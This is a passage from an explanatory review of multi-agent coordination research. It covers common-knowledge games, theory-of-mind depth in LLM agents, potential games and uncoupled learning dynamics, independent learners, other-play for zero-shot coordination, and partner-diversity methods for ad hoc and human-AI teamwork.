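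Someone who arrives at 8:50 knows there is time for coffee, but their colleague may arrive at 9:00 and have to go to the office, so the office is the cautious choice. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both of them have time for coffee, but their colleague may have arrived at 8:50 and made that cautious choice, so the office is also safer at 8:40. The same argument applies at every earlier time. Always going to the office is the only policy that rules out a mismatch if both players follow it, and it would have left each player with $9.80.

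The regress has such drastic consequences here because a mismatch costs so much. If both colleagues always went to the canteen before 9:00, they would miss each other only when one arrived at 8:50 and the other at 9:00, which happens one time in six. With the other penalties unchanged, that policy would be better if a mismatch cost less than 6 cents.

Of the 802 players, 680 were on Mechanical Turk and 122 were students at the Technical University of Denmark. The students played up to 30 rounds and were not paid for their results. The Mechanical Turk players kept an average of $2.36. More than half of them lost everything, and only 46 of their 340 pairs finished ten rounds with any money left.

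Overall, people chose the canteen about 90% of the time when they arrived at 8:40 and about half the time when they arrived at 8:50. These rates hardly changed from round to round, even though nearly half the pairs that included an 8:50 arrival ended in a mismatch. Afterwards, Bolander and colleagues asked players for the latest time at which the canteen would be safe if they could agree on a time beforehand. About three quarters named a time between 8:30 and 8:50, and fewer than 4% correctly answered that no such time exists. When asked whether it would be common knowledge at 8:10 that both had arrived before 9:00, 89% said yes, though some may have been using "common knowledge" in its everyday sense.

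Bolander and colleagues conclude that people mistake a few levels of shared knowledge for common knowledge, but most of the choices were reasonable responses to how other people played. When a player arrived at 8:40, their colleague arrived at either 8:30 or 8:50. A colleague arriving at 8:30 was at least 90% likely to choose the canteen, and one arriving at 8:50 was about 50% likely to. The player therefore had roughly a 70% chance of finding the colleague in the canteen, which made it the better choice. For a player arriving at 8:50, that chance fell to about 45%, so the canteen and the office were almost equally good. A player who arrived at 8:20 and followed the argument to its end by going to the office would nearly always have been there alone, because always going to the office works only if the partner does it too.

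### Does it help to reason one level deeper?

*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests how the depth of two agents' reasoning about each other affects their coordination. *Theory of mind* is the ability to reason about what others think, and its *order* is how many levels deep that reasoning goes. An order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment. An order-1 agent assumes its partner is order 0, predicts the partner's action and chooses the best response. An order-2 agent does the same but assumes its partner is order 1.

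The agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, a language model Meta released in 2024. Mu and colleagues set each agent's order by having the model predict its partner's action through the required number of levels before choosing its own. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether language models represent their partners unprompted.

In the simplest task, two agents choose A or B at the same time for 15 rounds. They each get 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same, so the maximum is 75. Each agent sees what its partner chose in the previous round, and every game starts as though both had just chosen the same option. Suppose that was A:

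| Agent's order | What it expects its partner to do | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stay with A, as if the partner were a fixed object | B |
| 1 | Switch to B, as an order-0 agent would | A |
| 2 | Stay with A, as an order-1 agent would | B |

Two order-0 agents both switch to B, then both switch back to A, and so on. Two order-1 agents each wait for the other to switch, so both stay with A for the whole game. Both pairs scored 0 in all 30 runs. An order-0 agent and an order-1 agent choose differently in the first round. After that, each expects the other to repeat its choice, so they keep scoring and reach 75. An order-1 agent paired with an order-2 agent also scored 75, but two order-2 agents scored 0, as did an order-0 agent paired with an order-2 agent.

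Mu and colleagues call two agents *aligned* when their orders differ by one. Alignment also mattered in tasks with more possible moves. When two agents had to cross a small grid without blocking each other, aligned pairs took about 6 steps, while the others averaged between 23 and the limit of 30. In a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen, aligned pairs took 44 to 51 steps on average to deliver a soup and the others took 84 to 100, where 100 meant failure.

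Mu and colleagues argue that an agent should focus on how its partner thinks, instead of just reacting to what it does. The game with two options gives only weak support for this, because partners of orders 0 and 2 behave identically in it. Merging the orders that predict the same behaviour would leave two types of partner, one that switches after a failure and one that doesn't. An agent that knew which type it had could score 75 without knowing how its partner reasoned.

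### An agent that adapts to its partner's order

Mu and colleagues also built an agent that estimates its partner's order as it plays. In each round, it predicts what a partner of order 0, 1 or 2 would do, acts on one of these predictions, and then checks all three against the partner's actual choice. They tried two rules for deciding which prediction to use:

- **Follow-the-Leader** uses the order that has made the fewest wrong predictions so far.
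- **Hedge** gives each order a weight and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. All three weights start equal, and each wrong prediction cuts that order's weight by about 63%.

In the game with two options, both versions worked well with partners of a fixed order. Follow-the-Leader scored 75 with partners of order 0 or 2. It scored 70 with partners of order 1 because it started by assuming order 0 and lost one round before correcting that assumption. Hedge averaged between 70 and 73.

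Two Follow-the-Leader agents scored 0 together. They start in the same position and follow the same rule, so they make the same prediction and choose the same option. When the prediction turns out to be wrong, both correct it in the same way at the same time, so they choose the same option again.

Two Hedge agents averaged 68.17 because their random draws eventually lead them to use different predictions. One then switches while the other stays, and they score. After that, all three orders predict that the partner will repeat its choice, so the pair stays coordinated.

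Much of this success comes from the randomness. Two agents would average about 70 points if they followed a version of the wait-or-move rule in which each tosses a coin after every failure to decide whether to switch. An agent using the same rule would also average about 70 with a partner of order 0, 1 or 2, without estimating anything about that partner.

In Overcooked, the two learning rules did about equally well when adaptive agents played together, averaging roughly 51 steps. When Mu and colleagues had different kinds of agent play together in the same game, the Follow-the-Leader agent averaged 48 steps, compared with 56 for the best fixed-order agent. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning, with no explicit model of its partner's reasoning, averaged 49.

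Finally, Mu and colleagues added a third option to the simple game. The agents still scored whenever they chose differently, so each choice by the partner now had two good responses. The results below are for agents that saw only the previous round, and they are averaged over which agent was the first player.

| Orders | Score with two options | Score with three options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 41 |
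| 1 and 1 | 0 | 54 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 59 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 65 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 74 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 54 |

With three options, agents that chose at random would average 50. The pair of orders 0 and 1 still did best, but the pair of orders 1 and 2 did little better than chance, and worse than the unaligned pair of orders 0 and 2. An order-2 agent has to guess which of two good responses its partner will choose, so its extra level of reasoning makes its prediction less reliable. Mu and colleagues also raised the language model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, from 0.1 to 0.9, so the third option may not explain all of the change.

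## Can agents learn to cooperate while ignoring each other?

In the repeated game with two options, agents that tossed a coin after every failure would have done about as well as agents that modelled each other's reasoning. Partners who stay together for many rounds can adjust to what happened last time, so they may not need to know much about each other. An *independent learner* relies entirely on such adjustment. It updates its policy using its own actions, observations and rewards, and treats its partners as part of the environment.

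An independent learner's environment keeps changing because its partners are learning too. An action that brought a high reward yesterday may bring a low one today only because a partner has changed its behavior. Whether independent learners reach stable behavior depends on how their rewards are related and how they adjust.

### Taking turns to improve

Suppose the players in a finite common-payoff game take turns, and each switches to a best response whenever that would earn more. Every switch raises the shared payoff, so the players never return to a combination of choices they have left. Since there are finitely many combinations, the switching must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium, where no player would gain by changing alone. A player can find its best response without seeing its partners by trying each of its options while their choices stay fixed, then keeping the one that earns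 the most.

The argument also covers some games in which the players' payoffs differ. A *potential game*, a class that Monderer and Shapley analysed in 1996, has a single function of all the players' choices, called the potential. Whenever one player changes its choice, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff.

For example, two delivery vans can each take a bridge or a tunnel, and each route is slower if both use it. Each van's goal is to minimize its own travel time, so when one switches to a faster route, the potential falls.

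| Van 1 | Van 2 | Van 1's minutes | Van 2's minutes | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Bridge | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Bridge | Tunnel | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Tunnel | Bridge | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Tunnel | Tunnel | 25 | 25 | 40 |

If both vans start on the bridge and van 2 moves to the tunnel, van 2 saves 5 minutes and the potential falls by 5. Neither van can then gain by moving, so they stop switching. But if both vans react at the same time, both move to the tunnel, find it slower and go back. They can repeat this forever because each switch would save time if the other van stayed where it was.

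Smaller steps can prevent this. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) extends potential games to tasks that involve a sequence of decisions, where the potential depends on the agents' whole policies. Each agent makes the small change to its policy that would most increase its own reward. In a potential game, that change also does the most to increase the potential. When all the agents update at once, they therefore make the same joint change as a single learner that controlled all of them and was trying to increase the potential.

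Leonardos and colleagues prove that the agents reach a point where none could gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. The number of steps grows at most in proportion to 1/ε² if the agents can calculate exactly which direction to adjust their policies in, and 1/ε⁶ if they estimate that direction from experience. Halving ε could therefore take 4 times as many steps with exact calculation and 64 times as many with estimates.

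These results assume that agents see the complete state. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) drops that assumption for tasks like the Mars rovers', where agents affect each other only through their rewards. Each agent sees only its own actions and observations, never communicates, and bases its choices on a short window of recent history. The agents still reach an approximate equilibrium, provided that old observations quickly become uninformative about the current state. The work needed doesn't grow exponentially with the number of agents, unlike in earlier methods where agents share information.

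An equilibrium can still be a poor result. If the two vans start with the same probability of taking the bridge and always make the same small adjustments, each ends up taking it three times in four. Either route then takes 17.5 minutes on average, so neither van would save time by changing how often it takes the bridge. If they took different routes, they would average 12.5 minutes.

### What if nobody knows the others' payoffs?

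In a common-payoff game, an agent that knows its own payoffs knows everyone's. Without a link of this kind, learners may never settle. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, study *uncoupled* rules, under which a player's adjustments can depend on its own payoffs and on what everyone is doing, but not on the others' payoffs. They prove that no uncoupled rule leads to equilibrium in every game, under these assumptions:

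- Players adjust continuously and smoothly, and nothing in the rule is random.
- Each adjustment depends only on the players' current strategies, meaning the probabilities with which they choose each action. Players have no other memory.
- Every game under consideration has exactly one equilibrium, so players don't have to choose between several.
- The rule must lead to that equilibrium from any starting point, and small disturbances near it must die away.

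One of their proofs uses three players in a circle, who each choose red or blue and earn 1 if their colour differs from the next player's. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses each colour half the time. If player 3 instead earns about 1.083 when it chooses red and player 1 chooses blue, player 3 is indifferent between the colours only if player 1 chooses red 52% of the time. In the new equilibrium, player 1 therefore chooses red 52% of the time, and the others still choose each colour half the time.

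A rule that works in the new game must leave player 1 at 52%. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, and an uncoupled rule can't use player 3's payoffs, so it must also leave player 1 at 52% in the original game as long as the others are at 50%. The same reasoning applies to any percentage close to 50 and to each of the three players, so the rule doesn't move a player who strays alone back toward 50%. This means that the growth rates of small disturbances add up to zero. They can't all be negative, so some disturbances never die away.

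Aumann and Brandenburger showed that players are in equilibrium if they are rational and know their own payoffs and one another's choices. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that their uncoupled players have exactly this information, but it isn't enough to lead them to equilibrium.

The theorem leaves room for special families of games. Uncoupled rules can reach equilibrium in two-player potential games, for instance, where a player's own payoffs reveal something about its partner's. Memory and randomness help too. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006), players act in rounds and see what everyone did, but still know only their own payoffs. They follow a simple rule:

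1. If everyone made the same choices in the last two rounds, and yours was a best response, repeat it.
2. Otherwise, choose at random.

If the game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, the players eventually find one and stay there, though remembering only one round isn't enough in general. The rule is little more than a blind search. If ten players have three options each and there is only one equilibrium, they hit on it by chance about once in 59,000 rounds. They usually have to do so twice in a row, which would take on the order of 3.5 billion rounds.

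Memory can also help without randomness. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2025) let players keep extra internal variables, such as forecasts of their payoffs. They prove that for almost any equilibrium in which every player uses all its options, some uncoupled rule leads there from nearby starting points. But no single rule works for every game, because they construct pairs of games in which any rule that succeeds near one game's equilibrium must fail near the other's.

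Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) reported in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that nobody had found a rule that converges in all games and takes a reasonable amount of computation at each step. They conjecture that no such rule exists unless computing an equilibrium is much easier than computer scientists believe.

### Why do independent learners miss the best outcome?

When agents share a payoff, the harder problem is which equilibrium they reach. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) illustrates this with the climbing game, in which agents A and B each have three actions.

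| | B picks b0 | B picks b1 | B picks b2 | Average against a random B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A picks a0** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| **A picks a1** | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| **A picks a2** | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |
| **Average against a random A** | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 | |

The best outcome is 11, when A picks a0 and B picks b0. Claus and Boutilier's agents use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. They begin by choosing almost at random and gradually favour the actions with the highest estimates. Each agent therefore faces a nearly random partner early on, and its estimates end up close to the averages in the table. A comes to prefer a2 and B b2, so they start out earning 5.

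They then recover part of the lost payoff. While A keeps picking a2, B discovers that b1 earns 6. Once B has switched, A discovers that a1 earns 7. They stay there because either agent would lower the payoff by switching alone. To reach 11, they would have to switch to a0 and b0 in the same round, and if only one did, they would get −30. If B picked only b0 or b1, a0 would become A's best choice only when B picked b0 more than about 77% of the time.

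Even the partial climb depends on how much the agents experiment. Suppose each agent picks its two less favoured actions equally often when it experiments. Moving from b2 to b1 benefits B only once A experiments in less than 8% of rounds, and moving from a2 to a1 benefits A only once B experiments in less than about 5.4%. But the less an agent experiments, the longer it takes to notice that another action has become better. Claus and Boutilier prove that Q-learners will almost certainly settle on an equilibrium if they keep trying every action but experiment less and less. They warn that this guarantee may have little practical value in complicated games, because each shift can take a long time.

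Paying attention to the partner didn't help much by itself. Claus and Boutilier also tested *joint-action learners*, which see what their partner does, learn the value of every combination of actions, and track how often the partner picks each action. In a simple game with two equally good ways to coordinate, these agents learned only slightly faster than independent learners. They judged each action by averaging its values over the partner's likely choices, which gave nearly the same estimate that an independent learner gets from experience.

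The extra knowledge was more useful when the agents were optimistic. In another game, two equilibria were worth 10 and a third was worth 2, but the agents lost 10 if each aimed for a different one of the two best equilibria. Ordinary joint-action learners sometimes ended up with 2. In preliminary tests, joint-action learners reached 10 every time if they judged each action by the best reward it could bring, weighted by the chance that their partner would choose the matching action.

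*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a longer task, where two predators chase two prey around a grid. Predators that learned the values of joint actions, but averaged over each other's possible moves, coordinated no more than independent learners. When each predator instead did its part of the best joint action, they caught faster prey 42% sooner on a small grid with unlimited stamina. This didn't help on a larger grid, where they had usually never tried that joint action. A predator could also catch prey alone, so the two had less reason to cooperate than agents in the climbing game.

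### Independent learning with neural networks

Many researchers expected independent learning to work badly in complex tasks and turned to centralised training, in which a shared evaluator may see the whole state while the agents train. Each agent later acts on its own observations. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) challenged this expectation in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* They tested independent PPO on battles from the video game StarCraft II, in which each agent controls one unit of a team. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard learning method that clips each update to limit how much a policy can change at once.

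| Battle | Independent PPO won | PPO with a central evaluator won |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 80% | 0% |
| 6 units against 8 | 60% | 9% |
| 8 units against 9 | 90% | 80% |
| 3 units against 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 units against 1 | 100% | 100% |

Without clipping, the independent learners did badly, and slowing their learning didn't fix this. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that clipping helps agents cope with partners who are also changing. They also suggest that these battles don't contain the kind of trap in the climbing game, perhaps because the agents can coordinate through a sequence of easier decisions.

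The agents all shared the same network parameters, so they were less separate than the word "independent" implies. The battles may also have required little coordination in response to events. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) cites later work showing that agents could win many of the original StarCraft battles while ignoring everything they saw except the time step.

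Results from other tasks are mixed. In a board game that combined cooperation with competition, *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026) found that the central evaluator learned faster and earned more than independent learners. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared methods that use centralised training and found that many of the best performers on StarCraft fell behind standard methods on purely cooperative tasks. They didn't test independent learners, but their results are a reason not to generalise from StarCraft, either for or against independent learners.

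### Agents that learn to be predictable

Tessera and colleagues also tested what independent learners come to know about each other. Four agents each chose an action and predicted the others' choices, and they shared a reward for correct predictions. Agents that could see and remember their neighbours' previous actions scored 9.97. Agents that could see nothing, not even their own past actions, still scored about 9.

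The blind agents couldn't work out what their partners were doing, but they didn't need to. Because they had trained together, they could all settle into simple habits and learn to expect them from each other. Each agent's policy fitted its partners' policies without representing them separately, much as a car programmed to keep right fits the habits of other drivers.

The agents coordinated this well only with partners they had trained with. When Tessera and colleagues replaced two of the four with agents that followed fixed policies, scores fell to between 4 and 5. The agents that could see and remember did no better than the blind ones, because training had given them little reason to use what they saw. The original agents had become predictable to one another through convergence, but they hadn't learned to predict unfamiliar partners.

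The same kind of network could learn to predict its partners when the task required it. Tessera and colleagues trained new agents alongside two partners that repeated fixed cycles of actions and started each game at a random point in the cycle. An agent could not rely on habits formed in training to know where its partners would start. The agents with memory learned to recognise the cycles and predict the next action, agents without memory did worse, and the blind agents failed.

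## What must an agent find out about an unfamiliar partner?

Tessera and colleagues' agents learned to predict their partners only when training made prediction necessary. Outside the laboratory, many partners are strangers, such as a car from another company or a person using a robot for the first time. The agent doesn't know which conventions they follow, and it may get only one chance to coordinate with each.

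*Ad hoc teamwork* means cooperating with unfamiliar partners without prior agreement. Stone and colleagues posed it as a research challenge in 2010. A typical example is a robot that joins a football team it has never played with. It can learn about its teammates during the match but can't assume they prepared for its arrival.

In *zero-shot coordination*, developers can agree on a training method, but each trains its agents alone, and agents from different developers never practise together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of self-driving cars from different companies meeting in new traffic situations. Each agent knows how its partner was trained, but not what behaviour it learned.

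### Ten levers

Self-play does not reward an agent for being able to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent that trains with a copy of itself settles on one of the nine and always scores 1 with that copy. A separately trained agent also settles on one of the nine, but there is only a 1 in 9 chance that it is the same one, so the two agents average 0.11 points together.

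*Other-play* changes the training partner. The agent still practises with a copy of itself, but the copy sees the game with its labels shuffled. The shuffle must leave the rules and payoffs unchanged, so the nine levers can swap places with one another while the tenth stays put. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

average of J(π, φ(π)) over all relabellings φ,

where J is the expected reward of the pair and φ(π) is the same policy with its labels shuffled.

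Suppose the agent pulls the tenth lever with probability x and otherwise pulls one of the other nine. Its average reward is 0.9x² + (1 − x)²/9, which is 0.11 when x is 0 and peaks at 0.9 when x is 1. Two agents that learn this way both pull the tenth lever, although neither has any information about the other except how it trained. Pulling the tenth lever would still be the right choice if it paid only 0.2.

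Other-play works only when the options differ in more than their labels. In the side-of-the-road game, swapping left and right changes nothing, so two other-play agents would match only half the time. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) also point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that several incompatible policies can do equally well by other-play's standard, so separately trained agents may choose different ones. They add a rule for breaking such ties.

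### Other-play in a card game

Hu and colleagues also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other hints about colours and numbers, and score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. The colours are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them during training.

For each method, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with different random starting points and network designs. Some agents also had to predict whether each of their cards was safe to play or discard.

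| Training | Score with a copy | Score with the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| Other-play | 23.9 | 15.3 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.1 | 17.7 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.1 | 22.1 |

The self-play agents had invented codes. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner read the hint as "play your second card". Other-play rules out codes that depend on a particular colour but still allows codes that treat every colour alike. One other-play agent used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Card prediction alone helped slightly more than other-play, probably because it encouraged agents to act on what a hint literally revealed.

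Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with separately trained agents of the same design, so a good score with other artificial agents doesn't guarantee that an agent will work well with people.

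Companies that agreed on other-play would still write their own code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters by training other-play agents with 11 versions of the same program, which differed in details such as network design and learning schedule. In another cooperative game, Yokai, agents scored an average of 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions. The similar scores are encouraging, but one team wrote all the versions and had already discarded 11 others whose agents played poorly even with copies of themselves.

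### Working out which kind of partner it is

When the agent can't count on a shared training method, it has to learn from what its partner does. *Type-based inference* starts with a list of candidate policies, or types, and a probability for each. After every observation, the agent updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule:

P(type | action) ∝ P(action | type) × P(type).

It then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward, given the updated probabilities.

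In a task that Rahman and colleagues used in their 2023 work on minimum coverage sets, two agents on a grid each walk to one of four corners, and their shared reward depends on where they end up.

| | Partner at A | Partner at B | Partner at C | Partner at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent at A** | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **Agent at B** | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| **Agent at C** | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| **Agent at D** | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

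Suppose there are four types of partner. Each goes to its favourite corner 55% of the time and to each of the other three 15% of the time. The agent initially assigns each type a 25% probability, and finds out where its partner went only after both have arrived.

If the partner goes to C, the probability that it favours C rises to 0.55 × 0.25 / (0.55 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.15 × 0.25), or 55%. A second visit to C raises it to 82%.

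| Visits to C so far | Probability that partner favours C | Going to A earns | Going to C earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 5.50 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 55% | 5.58 | 5.48 |
| 2 | 82% | 5.65 | 5.91 |

After one visit, the agent thinks its partner probably favours C, and the best response to a partner that favours C is to go to C. But the agent should go to A, mainly because going to C would earn only 3 on average if the partner turned out to favour D. After two visits, following the partner to C is worth the risk. The agent can make both decisions without knowing why its partner favours C.

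The method can fail if the partner's type isn't on the list. For example, a partner that strictly alternated between C and D would fit none of the four types, and the agent would never learn to predict that partner's next move, however long it watched. The designer therefore has to decide which types to include.

### Which partners belong on the list?

Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022) argue in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* that choosing training partners to behave as differently as possible wastes training. They call differences between partners superficial when one policy is a best response to all of them. For example, partners may take very different routes to the same corner, but the agent only has to meet them there.

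BRDiv trains a set of partners together with a response to each. It pairs every response with every partner and searches for a set in which each response scores highly with its intended partner and badly with the others. This favours partners that call for different responses.

They compared BRDiv with two methods that reward partners for behaving differently and with one that trains partners separately. For each method, they gave the resulting partners and responses to a type-based agent and tested it with new partners. The tests used three tasks:

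- **Cooperative Reaching:** two agents have to meet in a corner of a grid. Two corners pay 1 and the others pay 0.75.
- **Level-based foraging:** two agents collect three objects, which they can only pick up together. They need to agree on the order.
- **Simple Cooking:** two cooks chop a tomato, blend a carrot, put both on a plate and serve it.

Agents trained with BRDiv's partners generally did best in the reaching and foraging tasks. Across all the methods, sets of partners with higher BRDiv scores tended to produce better agents, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 in the two tasks. But BRDiv's agents did worse than those from the other methods in Simple Cooking when the new partners could do only part of the job. BRDiv favors partners that score highly with their intended responses, so its agents get little practice at helping incompetent ones.

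BRDiv can also overlook partners that matter. In the four-corner task, a good set of training partners would have one for each corner. With four partners, the BRDiv score is seven times the total for the intended pairs minus twice the total for all other pairs.

| Training partners | Total for intended pairs | Total for other pairs | BRDiv score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each corner | 36 | 48 | 156 |
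| Two for A and two for B | 40 | 40 | 200 |

The method prefers the set with duplicates because meeting at A or B earns more, and because an agent at A still earns 6 with a partner at C. An agent trained on that set would never practise meeting anyone at C or D, where it could earn 8. The 2023 work shows that changing the weight on mismatched pairs can't fix this.

Rahman and colleagues proposed aiming for the *minimum coverage set* instead, a smallest set of policies that contains at least one best response to every possible partner policy. Their algorithm, L-BRDiv, approximates this set. It still maximises the scores of the intended pairs, but each pair must also score higher, by a small margin, than its partner policy would with any other response and than its response would with any other partner. The algorithm puts more weight on any condition that the policies break and reduces the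 weight once they meet it.

Two identical responses can't beat each other, so the set with duplicates violates these conditions. The set with one partner for each corner meets them; at corner C, for instance, the intended pair earns 8 and the alternatives earn at most 6.

L-BRDiv found responses for all four corners, while the earlier methods did not. It also found all three policies in the minimum coverage set of a small matrix game, where the earlier methods found two. In foraging, the set has six policies, one for each order of collecting the objects, and L-BRDiv found five in three of the four runs and four in the other. Its agents earned more reward with new partners in these three tasks. In a version of the corner task where the reward is 1 for meeting in any corner and 0 for missing each other, all the methods found the whole set and did about equally well.

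### Does an agent need to learn from people?

Training on human behaviour is another way to prepare an agent for human partners. Carroll and colleagues tested this in five Overcooked kitchens. They recorded 12 to 17 games per kitchen in which people played together, and trained a neural network to imitate the players. They then trained a new agent with this imitation as its partner. For comparison, they trained other agents by self-play and in a population of artificial agents that learned together.

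Sixty people on Mechanical Turk each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation earned more than the other two in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the remaining two. Carroll and colleagues attribute part of this to its flexibility. The self-play agents used only one of two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In Coordination Ring, they walked in only one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the imitation used both pots and usually adapted to the person's direction when it was carrying onions.

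The human model gave the agent experience of how people act but no account of what they wanted or believed. It was also crude and sometimes got stuck walking into other players. In a related experiment, a planning agent did well when it had an exact copy of its simulated partner's policy, but it could get caught in loops when its model was only approximately right. The agents trained by reinforcement learning coped better with an imperfect model.

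*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) got better results without recording anyone. Its method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents separately through self-play. It saves untrained, half-trained and fully trained copies of each agent, making a pool of 96 partners. A new agent then learns to respond to the whole pool. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

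In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a variety of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups on average than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a model that imitates people. Players also preferred it as a partner, though their preference for it over the agent trained with the imitation model was only just statistically significant.

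Tests with artificial partners showed which part of the pool mattered most:

| Agents in the training pool | Soups with an imitation of people | Soups with varied self-play agents | Soups with untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained, with varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Fully trained, half-trained and untrained | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |

Adding weak partners to training more than doubled the soups an agent delivered with a partner that imitated people. Adding more partners of the same kinds made less difference. When Strouse and colleagues varied the number of self-play agents, deliveries rose from 8.4 soups with four agents to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128. Weak partners may have helped partly because people often stand still, which well-trained agents rarely do.

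The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Strouse and colleagues also found that an agent trained with an imitation of people did better than a self-play agent. They trained their imitation on about a third as much data per kitchen as Carroll and colleagues, and compared training with a single human model to training with a pool of 96 partners. Their results show that an agent can do without human data, but not that adding such data to a varied pool would be useless, and they suggest combining the two.

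People bring different conventions to the game. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent trained on a range of conventions and tested with 25 people in Coordination Ring. It was the only agent tested whose teams scored higher than people did with an expert human partner. The researchers say it did well both because it had learned several conventions that people use and because it coped better when people departed from them.

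### Varied partners or varied situations?

A new partner may both follow an unfamiliar policy and lead the agent into situations it has never practised. Carroll and colleagues recognised that their human model might have helped only by exposing the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely because their planning agents could handle any situation and still did badly with a simulated person.

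Gessler and colleagues later strengthened this explanation by showing that wider practice recovers most of the points that self-play agents lose with new partners. They also played with Carroll and colleagues' trained agents, including the one that had learned from human data. Even in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, leaving plates on several counters could make these agents stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion, although they had all the skills they needed to continue.

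The improvement Strouse and colleagues got from training with weak partners is ambiguous for the same reason. An untrained cook leaves things in odd places and stands in the way, so it exposes the agent to new situations as well as a new policy, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

If situations matter most, an agent might do well with new people after practising with few partners in many different kitchens. Carroll and colleagues proposed training one agent for arbitrary layouts, which might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. *Cross-environment Cooperation* (Jha and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, varying the environments instead of relying on a large population of partners.

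*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes a test that can introduce new teammates and new layouts separately, which makes it easier to tell whether an agent fails because of its partner or its surroundings.

An agent can't learn what an arbitrary signal means by practicing in more situations, which is why such practice helped so little in the OvercookedV2 kitchen where pairs had invented their own signals. In some kitchens, no fixed policy works with every partner, so the cooks have to establish a signal while they play. Other-play helped in some of the new kitchens, but all the methods Gessler and colleagues tested did poorly in many of them, especially where agents had to adapt during the game.

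A varied pool doesn't guarantee that an agent will adapt either. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that the usual training maximises reward averaged over the pool, and proposes an agent that infers its partner's intent and adjusts its strategy to fit. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, argue that varied partners are not enough in larger teams, where there are more ways for members to work together. During training, they reward agents for influencing one another, so that the agents discover effective patterns of teamwork and can steer a team towards them. In a study with 30 people, where two people and one agent cooked together, teams performed better with this method than with the alternatives.

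The evidence therefore favours training in varied situations when agents can see everything and share a goal, and training with varied partners when success depends on a hidden convention. Neither is enough if the partner wants something that no training partner wanted. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, the agent that ruined the soup of a partner who loved tomatoes had trained by Fictitious Co-Play. Its training partners had all learned to earn the same reward, so it had no chance to learn that a cook might dislike onions.

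## Do trained agents and language models build partner models, and do these help?

A high score with many new partners doesn't by itself show whether an agent has learned to tell them apart or has found one policy that suits them all.

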